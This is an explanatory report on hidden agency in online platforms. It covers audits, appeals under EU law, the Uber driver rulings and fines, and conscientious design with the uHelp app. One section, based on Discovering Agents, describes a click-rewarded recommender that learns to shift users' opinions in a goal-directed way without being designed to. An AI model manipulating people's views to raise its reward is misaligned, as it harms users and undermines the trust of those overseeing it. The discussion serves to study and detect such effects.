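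Regulators can demand more than researchers can. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the EU as testing platforms' own risk assessments, especially on children's safety and addictive design. In November the EU told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). But platforms resist regulators too. Meta, TikTok and X are challenging demands for data by the UK regulator, Ofcom, and X called Ofcom's request "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*).

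Article 40 would not have helped with either audit above, because Instacart's shoppers were in the United States and Uber's drivers were in the UK. The drivers and Worker Info Exchange also could not have applied for internal data on their own, because they are not a research organisation.

### A test for whether software is pursuing something

Suppose an audit finds that a feed shows people a lot of angry posts. The software may select them because anger brings clicks, or the people's friends may just be angry. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a way to tell such cases apart. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

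Their first example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, 0.30. Now suppose somebody usually puts the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1. The two chances swap. A mouse that has had time to learn this will start choosing left, which shows that it was going right to get the cheese and not out of habit.

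The same test works on a feed. For example, a feed that learns from clicks might have two kinds of post to rank, family news and quarrels. The experimenter lets it train, notes which kind it puts first, changes how people's clicks depend on what it shows, and lets it train again.

| World in which the feed trains | Clicks per 100 views of family news | Clicks per 100 views of quarrels | What the click-trained feed puts first | What a chronological feed puts first |
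|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 12 | Quarrels | The newest post |
| Link reversed | 12 | 5 | Family news | The newest post |
| Link broken | 8 | 8 | No reason to prefer either | The newest post |

The experimenter could break the link between quarrels and clicks by replacing real clicks with random ones, so that every post gets 8 clicks per 100 views regardless of its content or position. Quarrels would then get no more clicks than other posts, and the feed would normally stop favouring them. It might still put them first by chance, so reversing the link is a clearer test. A chronological feed stays the same throughout and is therefore not an agent with respect to clicks.

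A ranking program passes the test only in combination with its retraining. If it stopped learning, it would go on promoting quarrels even after people had stopped clicking on them. Kenton and colleagues count the program together with its training process as the agent. They make the same point about a thermostat, which cannot adapt if somebody turns the heater into a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. By this reasoning, a company that chose a chronological feed to please advertisers, and would drop the feed if the advertisers left, is an agent, but the feed itself is not.

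The test can also separate a goal from a means to it. If a feed seeks clicks only because they lead to sales, it should stop adapting to changes in clicking once the experimenter cuts the connection between clicks and sales and retrains it. If it still adapts, clicks are a goal in themselves.

### Does a recommender aim to change people's opinions?

A recommender rewarded for clicks might learn to push people towards extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward it for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, in the hope that it would then gain nothing by changing the user.

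Kenton and colleagues show that the remedy can fail when the model is built from records of what past users clicked on, as is common. Those users' opinions had already shifted in response to recommendations, and the shifts affect the model's predictions. If people's opinions responded to recommendations differently, the model would predict different clicks and the recommender would learn to recommend different things. By the test, the recommender is therefore influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though nobody designed it to and it never observes them.

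This matters for hidden agency because a company can truthfully say that its recommender has no instruction to change anyone's views. Users could object to the change in their views whether it is a goal or a side effect, but the remedies differ. A company might correct a side effect by adjusting a few recommendations, but if the effect increases the system's reward, the system will tend to produce it again until somebody changes the reward.

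The test has limits even for an experimenter with full access, because the result depends on what they measure. If sales are the real goal but nobody records them, clicks will look like the goal. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that agents always choose the best available action, so an agent that learns poorly might pursue clicks without adapting enough for the test to detect it.

### What outsiders can do instead

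Kenton and colleagues assume that the experimenter can change how the world responds to the system and then watch it adapt. Outsiders can rarely do this to a commercial feed, because they cannot alter the clicks the company records, retrain the software or see the result. If 1,000 volunteers clicked at random on a platform with 100 million users, they would affect the data of only about 0.001% of users, and the ranking would hardly change.

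They can still gather weaker evidence:

- Volunteers can change their own behaviour. If random clicking gradually makes a person's feed less distinctive, the software is using that person's clicks. But a fixed rule such as "show more of whatever this user opened" would have the same result without any learning.
- Researchers can compare results before and after the company changes something, as in the Uber audit. Other things usually change at the same time.
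- Companies describe their aims to investors and customers. Uber's chief executive, for example, told investors in 2024 that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Such statements reveal what a company wants, but not everything its software has learned to do.
- Researchers can apply for a platform's internal data under Article 40. Records of the company's own past experiments would come closest to the full test.

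Combining several of these methods can make a strong case. If a company announces that it has stopped rewarding clicks, and quarrels then become rarer in donated feeds but not on a site that shows posts in chronological order, rewarding clicks had probably made them more common. Researchers have also begun to re-rank feeds inside users' browsers, which shows how the order affects people but not what the platform's software is optimizing for.

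### Apps that warn users

For commercial platforms, Noriega and colleagues suggested "conscientiousness sensors", small apps that would warn users when a platform conflicts with their values. The manifesto describes these apps in one sentence and doesn't include a design.

Privacy Bird, a browser add-on that AT&T released in 2002, did something similar for privacy. It let people state their privacy preferences and showed a bird that turned red if a website's policy conflicted with them. It relied on websites to publish their policies in a form that software could read, and many never did. It also checked only what a site promised, so it could not have detected a site breaking its own policy, as OkCupid's owner allegedly did by sharing users' photos.

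Like an audit, a sensor that checks conduct needs data from more than one user. An app on a single phone could not have detected that Instacart was charging other people less, since one shopper sees one price. The app would have to pool prices from many users, who would then have to trust whoever ran it with their shopping lists.

Some tools for workers pool data in this way. Binns and colleagues describe Shipt Calculator, which let workers for the American delivery company Shipt track and share their pay, and FairFare, which collects drivers' records to estimate how much US ride-hailing companies keep. These tools are less ambitious than a general sensor for values, but may work better because a worker's interest in pay is easy to measure. It is much harder to specify when a feed conflicts with somebody's belief in, say, fairness, and an app that guessed badly would give so many warnings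 that people would ignore them.

### Does exposure make the owner answerable?

Some critics object that an audit can reveal what software does without obliging its owner to explain or change anything. In a 2024 paper cited by Binns and colleagues, Birhane and others warn that AI audits often evaluate a system without considering accountability and leave out the people it affects.

The two audits support this objection to different degrees. Instacart ended its price tests within two weeks, without an order from a court or regulator. Uber disputed the figures and kept dynamic pricing. One likely reason for the difference is that Instacart's tests angered millions of potential customers who could easily shop elsewhere. Politicians of both parties were also worried about food prices at the time. Drivers who depend on Uber have less leverage, and one told the researchers that drivers had agreed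 to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". Two cases are too few to show that leverage decided the outcomes.

Instacart's retreat gave shoppers no lasting control, because the company chose which tests to end and could start others that shoppers would need another audit to discover. Laws can make such changes last. In January 2026, New York's attorney general wrote to Instacart about a state law that requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices. That law would apparently not cover a truly random test, and Groundwork Collaborative points out that the required label does not show whether the data raised or lowered a shopper's price. Maryland went further in April by banning personalised pricing in grocery stores, according to Consumer Reports.

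People who want a company to answer for its software usually need evidence first, although evidence alone doesn't force the company to change. A driver who suspects that Uber took half a fare can do little about it, but Worker Info Exchange already uses the audit's results in its campaigns. In Colorado, similar evidence from FairFare's work influenced a law that requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. Drivers can now identify and refuse bad trips, but the companies still set the price.

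## How can an affected person contest what a platform's software decides?

In the European Union, a person can ask a platform to reconsider a decision, take the dispute to an outside body, complain to a regulator or go to court. People often win when they dispute the removal of a single post. People who have lost a whole account win less often, mainly because platforms rarely hand over the evidence. Few of these routes require a platform to change the rule or program that caused a mistake.

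### One removed photo, from notice to remedy

To contest a decision effectively, a person needs notice of it, reasons for it, access to the evidence, a reviewer who can overturn it, a remedy, and some way for repeated errors to change the rule. A photographer from Czechia got most of these after Facebook removed an artistic nude photo, in a case described in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre is an independent body that reviews disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two other platforms.

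1. Notice: The photographer knew that the photo was gone. People find out much less easily when a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer users.
2. Reasons: The dispute was about the adult nudity policy of Meta, Facebook's owner. The photographer had blurred both nipples, in line with that policy. Someone who doesn't know which rule the platform applied has to guess what to argue.
3. Evidence: Meta sent the photo to the centre, so the centre's staff could compare it with the rule.
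4. A reviewer: The centre disagreed with Meta. Its decisions are not binding, however, so Meta could have ignored this one.
5. A remedy: Meta restored the photo in March 2026, about three months after the photographer filed the dispute. The centre had recommended showing it only to adults.
6. A changed rule: The process stopped short of this. The centre decides individual disputes and does not comment on general policy in its decisions, although it overturned 111 of the 229 nudity removals it reviewed that year. Nothing in the decision obliged Meta to find out why its moderation had missed the blurring.

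### Rights under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act allowed the photographer to go to the centre. Article 17 requires a platform to send a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because of illegal content or a breach of its rules. The platform must give the facts and the rule behind its decision, disclose whether it used software in the decision, and explain how to challenge it. A shadowban like those Reddit placed on some of the Zurich accounts would normally require a statement too.

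Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives people at least six months to complain to the platform about a decision, free of charge. The platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the right covers people attacked in a post as well as its author.

Under Article 21, either kind of complainant can go to a certified outside body such as the Appeals Centre. The platform usually pays the fees and has to cooperate in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision. Both sides can still go to court. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

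All three articles apply when a platform decides that somebody has broken a rule or the law. If a new ranking formula moves a shop from the first page of results to the fifth, the shop cannot appeal under them, because the platform has not accused it of a violation.

### How often do appeals succeed?

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents the almost 50 million reversals as a gain for users, but they are also decisions that platforms did not uphold when someone complained.

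Few people take a dispute further. The Appeals Centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were within its remit. It made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. It could review the content in nearly 3,000 of these cases, and it overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. It decided the other 7,378 in the user's favour by default because the platform had not supplied the content.

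| What the person disputed | Disputes within the centre's remit | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspension of an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The removal of a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A platform's refusal to remove a post | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted somebody else's post taken down, so the 59% figure is a poor guide for anyone trying to get an account back. In suspension cases, platforms supplied the content less than 3% of the time. Some told the centre they could not find it, and others sent only the user's profile text. A default decision is in the user's favour, but nobody has examined the case and the platform may not act on the decision. Counting defaults as wins would give users a misleading success rate of 88% across all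 decisions.

YouTube answered earlier criticism that it was holding back content by saying the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. That was a fair concern, since a disputed post may contain private information, but YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has begun to send content.

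Platforms do not consistently tell the centre what they did in response to its decisions, so how often they comply is unknown. TikTok reported that it had carried out a decision to restore a Romanian user's post and cancel the strike against the account. But three organisations that campaign against hate speech received more than 1,000 decisions on posts that platforms had left up, and the centre knows of only a handful that were implemented. In the other cases, the platforms rejected the decision or did not respond.

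### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

An overturn rate of 59% does not mean that platforms get 59% of their decisions wrong. People choose which decisions to contest, and they are more likely to contest one that seems mistaken. Suppose two platforms each remove 10,000 posts, and that reviewers always decide appeals correctly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed by mistake | 500 | 2,000 |
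| Mistaken removals that people appeal | 200 (40%) | 200 (10%) |
| Correct removals that people appeal | 190 (2%) | 200 (2.5%) |
| Overturn rate | 51% | 50% |
| Error rate | 5% | 20% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes, but its overturn rate is slightly lower. It may have hidden its appeal form, so that most people with a good case never find it. In general, the overturn rate is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

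where e is the error rate, a is the share of mistaken decisions that people appeal, and b is the share of correct decisions that they appeal. Published appeal statistics give the result of this formula but not a or b, so nobody can work back to e.

By the centre's own figures, how often it overturns platforms varies a lot with who files the dispute. It overturned them in 84% of the reviewed cases from digiQ, a Slovak group, and 64% of those from the Polish association Never Again. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, another organisation disputed hundreds of racist Instagram posts, and the centre overturned Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed so far. These groups picked posts that they thought clearly broke the rules. The platforms then narrowed the selection further by supplying the content for only some cases.

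Estimating the real error rate would require reviewing a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody contested. The reviewers should not know what the platform decided, since that might influence them.

### Was a person really involved? Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids companies of any kind from making decisions solely by software if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about how such software reaches its decisions.

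A company can therefore avoid the ban by showing that an employee took part in the decision. In three cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide how much that employee must do. It ruled on 4 April 2023.

In one case, Uber had permanently deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Uber's defence, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, was that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and then two members of its risk team examined the case. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that a lower court had accepted this as meaningful human intervention, noting that both employees had to agree.

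The appeal court examined what the employees had done. For three of the drivers, Uber could not adequately explain how its staff had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. It ruled that software alone had made those decisions. Uber had interviewed the remaining driver before the driver lost the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had been involved and ruled against that driver.

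A company can easily prove that an interview took place, but that is only rough evidence of real review, because an employee can listen and then do whatever the software recommends. How often staff overrule the software would be better evidence, though a low rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody checks it. The company could find out which by planting false alarms among the real ones and counting how many its staff catch. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 draft guidance similarly requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

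The other two cases were mainly about information. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber drivers asked how the company matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated average ratings, while Ola drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated journeys. A lower court had already found in 2021 that Ola made automated decisions about drivers. Their lawyer believed this was the first such finding for workers, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021). The appeal court largely sided with the drivers and ordered both companies to explain more about how these systems used the drivers' data.

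Uber argued that an explanation would help fraudsters and competitors. The court did not accept this as grounds for withholding everything, which seems right, because a driver accused of taking needless detours needs to know which trips are in question, but not the formula that flagged them.

Although the drivers had won a right to reasons, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had still not given two of the deactivated drivers, from the UK and Portugal, the information it owed them. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The drivers' union, ADCU, reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

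### Later rulings

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how software used their data to reach an automated decision. The case concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. If a company considers this information a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can therefore check the evidence without making it public, which would also address most of Valve's objection to explaining its bans on Steam.

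In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers it flagged for possible fraud or whose ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions, and says Uber has since stopped the violations.

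Uber has appealed the fine. It maintains that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes drivers whom the software suspended temporarily, and even a short suspension stops a driver's income from Uber.

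The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator, explains that the same complaint led to earlier fines of €10 million and €290 million. The drivers receive none of this money. A Swiss digital rights group that helped them is preparing a class action for compensation.

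PPC Land describes a European Commission proposal from November 2025 that would turn Article 22, the rule behind the fine, from an individual right into a set of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. A company could then rely on software alone even if a person could have made the decision. In a survey published by the Dutch authority in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know that they can currently ask for human intervention.

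### New rights for platform workers, in four countries

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than the GDPR for people who find work through an app. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can ask for a written explanation and a human review, and the platform must respond within two weeks. If a decision violated a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may include changing the software or no longer using it, so the directive links a person's successful complaint to a changed system more clearly than the other two laws do.

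Workers normally can't rely on a directive against a private company until it becomes national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft by 1 December (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

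If an app closes a Berlin courier's account this week, the courier therefore still has to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing German law. The EU can fine countries that miss deadlines for putting directives into national law, but it did not fine Germany €34 million over a whistle-blower directive until 2025, more than three years after that deadline.

### Do appeals make people feel fairly treated?

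*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020) reports an online experiment in which Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios presented people with an unfavourable moderation decision and varied whether and how they could appeal. They then measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the decision, and how much control people felt they had. None of the appeal designs did better on these measures than having no appeal.

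The appeals people wrote suggest a reason. Many disputed the particular decision, but they also objected to the use of software, to inconsistent enforcement, and to the platform's overall approach to moderation. A form for contesting one decision can't address these objections. But the experiment measured people's impressions, and an appeal can correct a mistake without improving anyone's opinion of the platform. For example, the Czech photographer's photo was restored, though the photographer may still think poorly of Facebook.

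In a 2021 study, *Contestability for Content Moderation*, Vaccaro and colleagues held design workshops with people from communities with bad experiences of moderation. The participants wanted people like themselves to be represented in decisions, clearer communication, and more compassion from platforms, none of which a faster appeal form would provide.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink and colleagues, 2022) combines recommendations from earlier research into a framework for designers. A contestable system has safeguards against harm, lets people influence decisions as they are made, explains its behaviour, accepts requests for human review, and gives the people affected and outside parties tools to examine it. The framework also covers how organisations develop and monitor such systems, so adding a way to complain at the end would not be enough.

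The framework is a synthesis of proposals, so it is not evidence that systems built this way treat people better. In a later study, Alfrink and colleagues made a video of an imaginary contestable camera car, used by a city to photograph its streets, and discussed it with 17 civil servants who worked with AI. The civil servants doubted whether the residents who took part would represent everyone else, and thought cities would need more staff and skills to respond to objections. Platforms have more money than most cities, but they would face the same question about whom the participants represent.

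### One case at a time, or together?

Individual appeals are the only practical way to correct mistakes that depend on the facts of one case. For example, a reviewer has to look at the photo to see the blurring, or find out whether a driver took a detour because a road was closed. A successful appeal also gives something back to the wronged person, which the fines against Uber have not done.

An individual appeal can fail because the software applied a bad rule correctly. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully discriminated against riders by reducing their access to shifts after they missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A sick rider who appealed under the company's own rules would have lost, because he had missed the shift. Unions brought the case and could challenge the rule itself without showing that the software had made an error.

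People can also pool evidence in a collective case. One driver cannot tell whether a deactivation was a rare accident, but 171 complaints suggest a pattern. The organisation behind the complaints can also pay for lawyers or an audit and protect its members from retaliation. But it chooses which cases to pursue and may leave out someone with an unusual problem. Organisations can also be short-lived, as the eBay sellers' associations were, so people cannot count on having one.

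Companies object that careful review would cost too much. Spending three minutes on each of the 165 million complaints from the Digital Services Act's first two years would take 8.25 million hours, or about 2,500 people working full-time for both years. Companies the size of Meta and Google could afford their share. But if every complaint took an hour, the companies would need about 50,000 people between them. It makes sense to save interviews and detailed investigations for decisions that threaten somebody's income, and to settle most disputes about single posts quickly.

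Both routes are slow. An average of 65 days is tolerable for someone disputing the removal of a holiday photo, but disastrous for a courier who pays rent from the account. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest many people lose earnings before anyone corrects a mistake. Collective cases can take far longer. The French drivers' complaint took six years to produce the largest fine, which Uber is still contesting.

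A platform could limit the damage by keeping an account open until a person has reviewed the case, except in cases of serious danger such as violence. Some fraudsters would then keep working for a few more days, but the platform could hold back the disputed payments in the meantime. An innocent driver could then go on earning, and a guilty one would gain little.

People can also abuse an easy appeals process. A spammer could contest every removal, and a political group could flood a platform with complaints about its opponents. The Digital Services Act lets platforms temporarily stop handling complaints, after a warning, from people who frequently file obviously unfounded ones. That protects reviewers' time, but it lets the company under challenge decide who has complained too often. An outside body could check these decisions without much work, since there should be far fewer of them than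 complaints.

Individual appeals would do more to change rules if platforms had to publish the results by rule and by type of error. The Appeals Centre's tables already show that it overturned 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods. People choose which decisions to appeal, so such a figure cannot prove that the rule or its enforcement is bad, but a regulator or a union can use it to decide where to take a random sample.

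## Can a platform be designed so that its agency is visible and correctable?

Designers can make much of a platform's agency visible by writing its rules in a form that both people and programs can read, and by having software record each breach. Making it correctable is harder, because somebody other than the owner needs the power to change the rules. The researchers who named hidden agency have proposed conscientious design as a method for doing both. But as of 2020, members of the app they use to illustrate it could not yet change its rules.

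### Three groups of values

Conscientious design begins before a platform exists, whereas audits and appeals deal with software that is already running. The designers choose the values that the platform should support, such as privacy or fairness, and turn them into rules for the software to apply. Noriega and colleagues sort these values into three groups:

- Thoroughness is technical quality. The software does what its specification requires, reliably and securely.
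- Mindfulness concerns the effects on individuals, such as whether they understand the system and can adjust it to their needs.
- Responsibility concerns what the platform owes to its users and to everyone else, including who is liable when something goes wrong.

On a dating site, for example, thoroughness would require that an answer marked as private stays private. Mindfulness would require that members understand who can copy their other answers. Responsibility would require the owner to help members whose answers a stranger has published.

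The method draws most on value-sensitive design, an older approach to building technology around people's values. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a study of software that assigns pupils to schools, gives the approach's definition of values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Value-sensitive designers identify whose values the technology affects, including people who will never use it. They also study how people understand these values and how the technology supports or undermines them.

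Noriega and colleagues apply this approach only to hybrid platforms, and add that each value should become a norm that software can apply. In 2021, Noriega and colleagues also used the management theorist W. Edwards Deming's work on quality as a model for continually improving a platform after its launch.

### Rules, code and experience

Noriega and colleagues look at every platform from three sides, which they call World, Institution and Technology, to connect values with software. On a ride-hailing platform, the World is the part of real life that matters to the service, such as drivers, passengers and cars. The Institution is the set of rules, including what counts as a missed pick-up. The Technology is the app and its servers.

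When a driver taps "picked up", the software checks the action against the rules. It may accept the action and update the trip record, log a breach, or ignore the action because no rule covers it. Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, call a platform cohesive if the situation in the world, its status under the rules and the software's records change together. For example, when a passenger gets into the car, the trip should also begin under the rules and in the software's records.

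A mismatch between a platform's stated rules and its code leaves room for hidden agency. Suppose a company tells drivers that each job goes to the nearest available car, but its code subtracts 100 metres from a car's distance for every tenth of a star the driver's rating is above 4.6. Ana is 400 metres from a passenger and has a rating of 4.6. Ben is 600 metres away with a rating of 4.9, so the code counts his distance as 300 metres and offers him the job. Ana gets no offer and may conclude that nobody nearby needed a ride.

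The company could remove the mismatch by deleting the deduction or announcing it. Ana would then know how the software chooses drivers, but she would still have no say in whether ratings count.

Several real cases fit the same scheme:

| Mismatch | Case |
|---|---|
| The software or staff depart from the stated rules | OkCupid promised notice before sharing data, but its owner allegedly shared photos without any |
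| People's experience differs from what the code does | Facebook users blamed friends for posts that the feed had left out |
| The rules leave out part of the world | Uber's definition of working time excludes the time drivers spend waiting for a job |

Cohesion alone does not rule out hidden agency. Instacart's price tests apparently worked as the company intended, but shoppers did not know about them. The rules must also be public, which Noriega and colleagues make a separate requirement. Even a cohesive platform with public rules can leave people powerless, as Valve does with its permanent bans.

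The 2023 paper also includes an integrity test, which requires that information enter or leave the platform only if the platform requests, admits or emits it. OkCupid would arguably have passed in 2016, because the test applies to each piece of information separately and does not cover what somebody can do with thousands of pieces.

### uHelp: from a parent's complaint to a rule in the software

The researchers' main example is uHelp, an app that helps single parents in and around Barcelona find someone to collect a child from school or lend a pushchair. Its developers work at a Spanish public research institute. The manifesto lists the values the app should reflect, such as reciprocity, safety and privacy, and states that the app should contain no hidden agency.

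Members are supposed to control the rules through a repeating cycle. Poblet and Sierra (2020), in *Understanding Help as a Commons*, give an example of a norm that a community might adopt to stop people from taking help without giving any. With some invented details, the cycle would go like this:

1. Members agree on the norm. Anyone who has received help more than five times in three months, without volunteering in that time, may make only one request a month.
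2. Software translates the norm into a formal condition: if help received > 5 and times volunteered = 0, then the monthly limit = 1. Somebody has to settle details that the members left open, such as whether an offer to help counts if the parent chose another volunteer.
3. The app applies the norm. A mother who has received help six times and never volunteered makes her second request of the month, and the app blocks it.
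4. Members revise the norm. They learn that she has been ill, vote for an exception, and the cycle starts again.

The mother would know which rule had stopped her request, and she could ask the people who made it to change it. The cycle therefore deals with both hidden agency and inadequate empowerment.

However, much of it was still a plan. In 2016 Noriega and colleagues described uHelp as a working prototype that "implements these ideas". Four years later, Poblet and Sierra reported that the app did not yet support collective agreements and had no way to resolve conflicts. Communities could decide whom to admit, and some members could remove others, but tools for writing, checking, debating and voting on norms had yet to be added.

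### What the field tests measured

In *uHelp*, Osman, Rosell and colleagues (2023) describe a test with single parents in Barcelona. They first discussed the idea with 18 parents, who liked it. After building the app, they watched the parents try it and found that many features needed explaining again, especially how a request travels from one person to another.

The parents then agreed to use the app for a month. A dashboard tracked the numbers of users, requests, and completed and expired tasks, but Osman and colleagues report none of these figures. They report only that the app needed a much more intuitive interface and that the parents remained interested.

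Poblet and Sierra describe a two-month pilot with a community of about 70 families, which grew to 267 members as parents invited people they knew. Another 27 communities were using the app. These numbers indicate that people were willing to join, but they don't measure how often someone who asked for help received it. Neither paper reports whether members understood the software better, or had more influence over it, than users of other apps. The tests therefore provide no direct evidence that conscientious design reduces hidden agency or empowers stakeholders.

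### A hidden effect inside uHelp

The developers did build uHelp's search for volunteers. CSIC's *uHelp* (2024), a leaflet from the Spanish research council, attributes the app's efficiency to this search. For each request, a parent sets a minimum level of trust and how far the request may travel, for example to friends of friends. The app then passes the request from person to person.

Osman and colleagues express trust as a number from 0 to 1 and judge a chain of people by its weakest link. Suppose Marta needs someone to collect her son, and sets the minimum at 0.8. She trusts Joan at 0.9. Joan trusts Pere at 0.85 and Laia at 0.6. The results are

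Pere: min(0.9, 0.85) = 0.85

Laia: min(0.9, 0.6) = 0.6

The app asks Pere but not Laia. Osman and colleagues mention that designers could multiply the numbers instead. Pere would then score 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, and the app would not ask him either. Marta would have chosen the same settings and would probably not notice the difference.

Laia doesn't find out that she wasn't sent the request. After each task, the parent can rate the volunteer, and a poor rating lowers the volunteer's trust level. Poblet and Sierra write that people with low trust receive fewer requests and may end up "de facto" ostracised. In early results, they add, these members' own requests for help increasingly went unanswered. The app keeps trust levels private so that members don't shame one another.

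That is a considerate reason, but it means a parent could gradually lose help without knowing why. Somebody with a grudge could also exploit the system by giving bad ratings. An app meant to be free of hidden agency may therefore contain some. The developers could reduce it without publishing anyone's ratings, for instance by privately telling members when trust in them has fallen and letting them respond.

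### A hospital accepts the worse match

Software can also record a breach and leave the response to people. *Governing Agents on the Web*, by Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, illustrates this with a simplified system for allocating donated organs, based on an earlier design for hospitals in Spain. Each hospital has a software agent that requests organs and receives offers. One norm forbids a hospital from accepting an organ if it has already been offered a better match.

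Suppose that the system scores matches from 0 to 1:

1. Hospital A's agent requests a kidney.
2. Hospital B offers one with a match quality of 0.9. The monitoring software records the offer, and from then on checks whether A accepts anything worse.
3. Hospital C offers a kidney with a match quality of 0.7.
4. Hospital A accepts C's offer. Because 0.7 is lower than 0.9, the monitor records a breach.
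5. The breach gives the institution that runs the system the power to withdraw A's certificate. Without a certificate, A can no longer accept or reject offers.

The institution does not have to use this power, so its staff can ask for an explanation first. The surgeon may have had a good reason, such as damage to the better-matched kidney that the score did not reflect. The hospital would learn from the record exactly which offers and norm were involved, much more than a banned Steam player learns.

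But the record is only as good as the scores. Charpenay and colleagues let the institution define a good match, and note that the criteria are complicated and change over time. Whoever sets the criteria has more influence over who gets a kidney than the monitor does. Hospitals may also be tempted to submit false information about their patients. Patients take no part in the system, so a patient who received the worse kidney might never hear about the better one.

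What the institution can see depends on its place in the system. Charpenay and colleagues compare four arrangements:

| What the institution does | What it can see | How it can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the norms | No offers or decisions | It can change the norms |
| Issues a certificate for each decision | Decisions, but not the negotiations behind them | It can refuse the next certificate |
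| Relays every message | The whole negotiation | It can block a decision immediately |
| Takes part as an agent alongside the hospitals | Whatever the hospitals send it | This depends on how the hospitals behave |

An institution that relays every message has the most control, but it can create hidden agency of its own. It could change A's acceptance into a rejection before passing it to C. A would find out only when C acknowledged a rejection that A had never sent.

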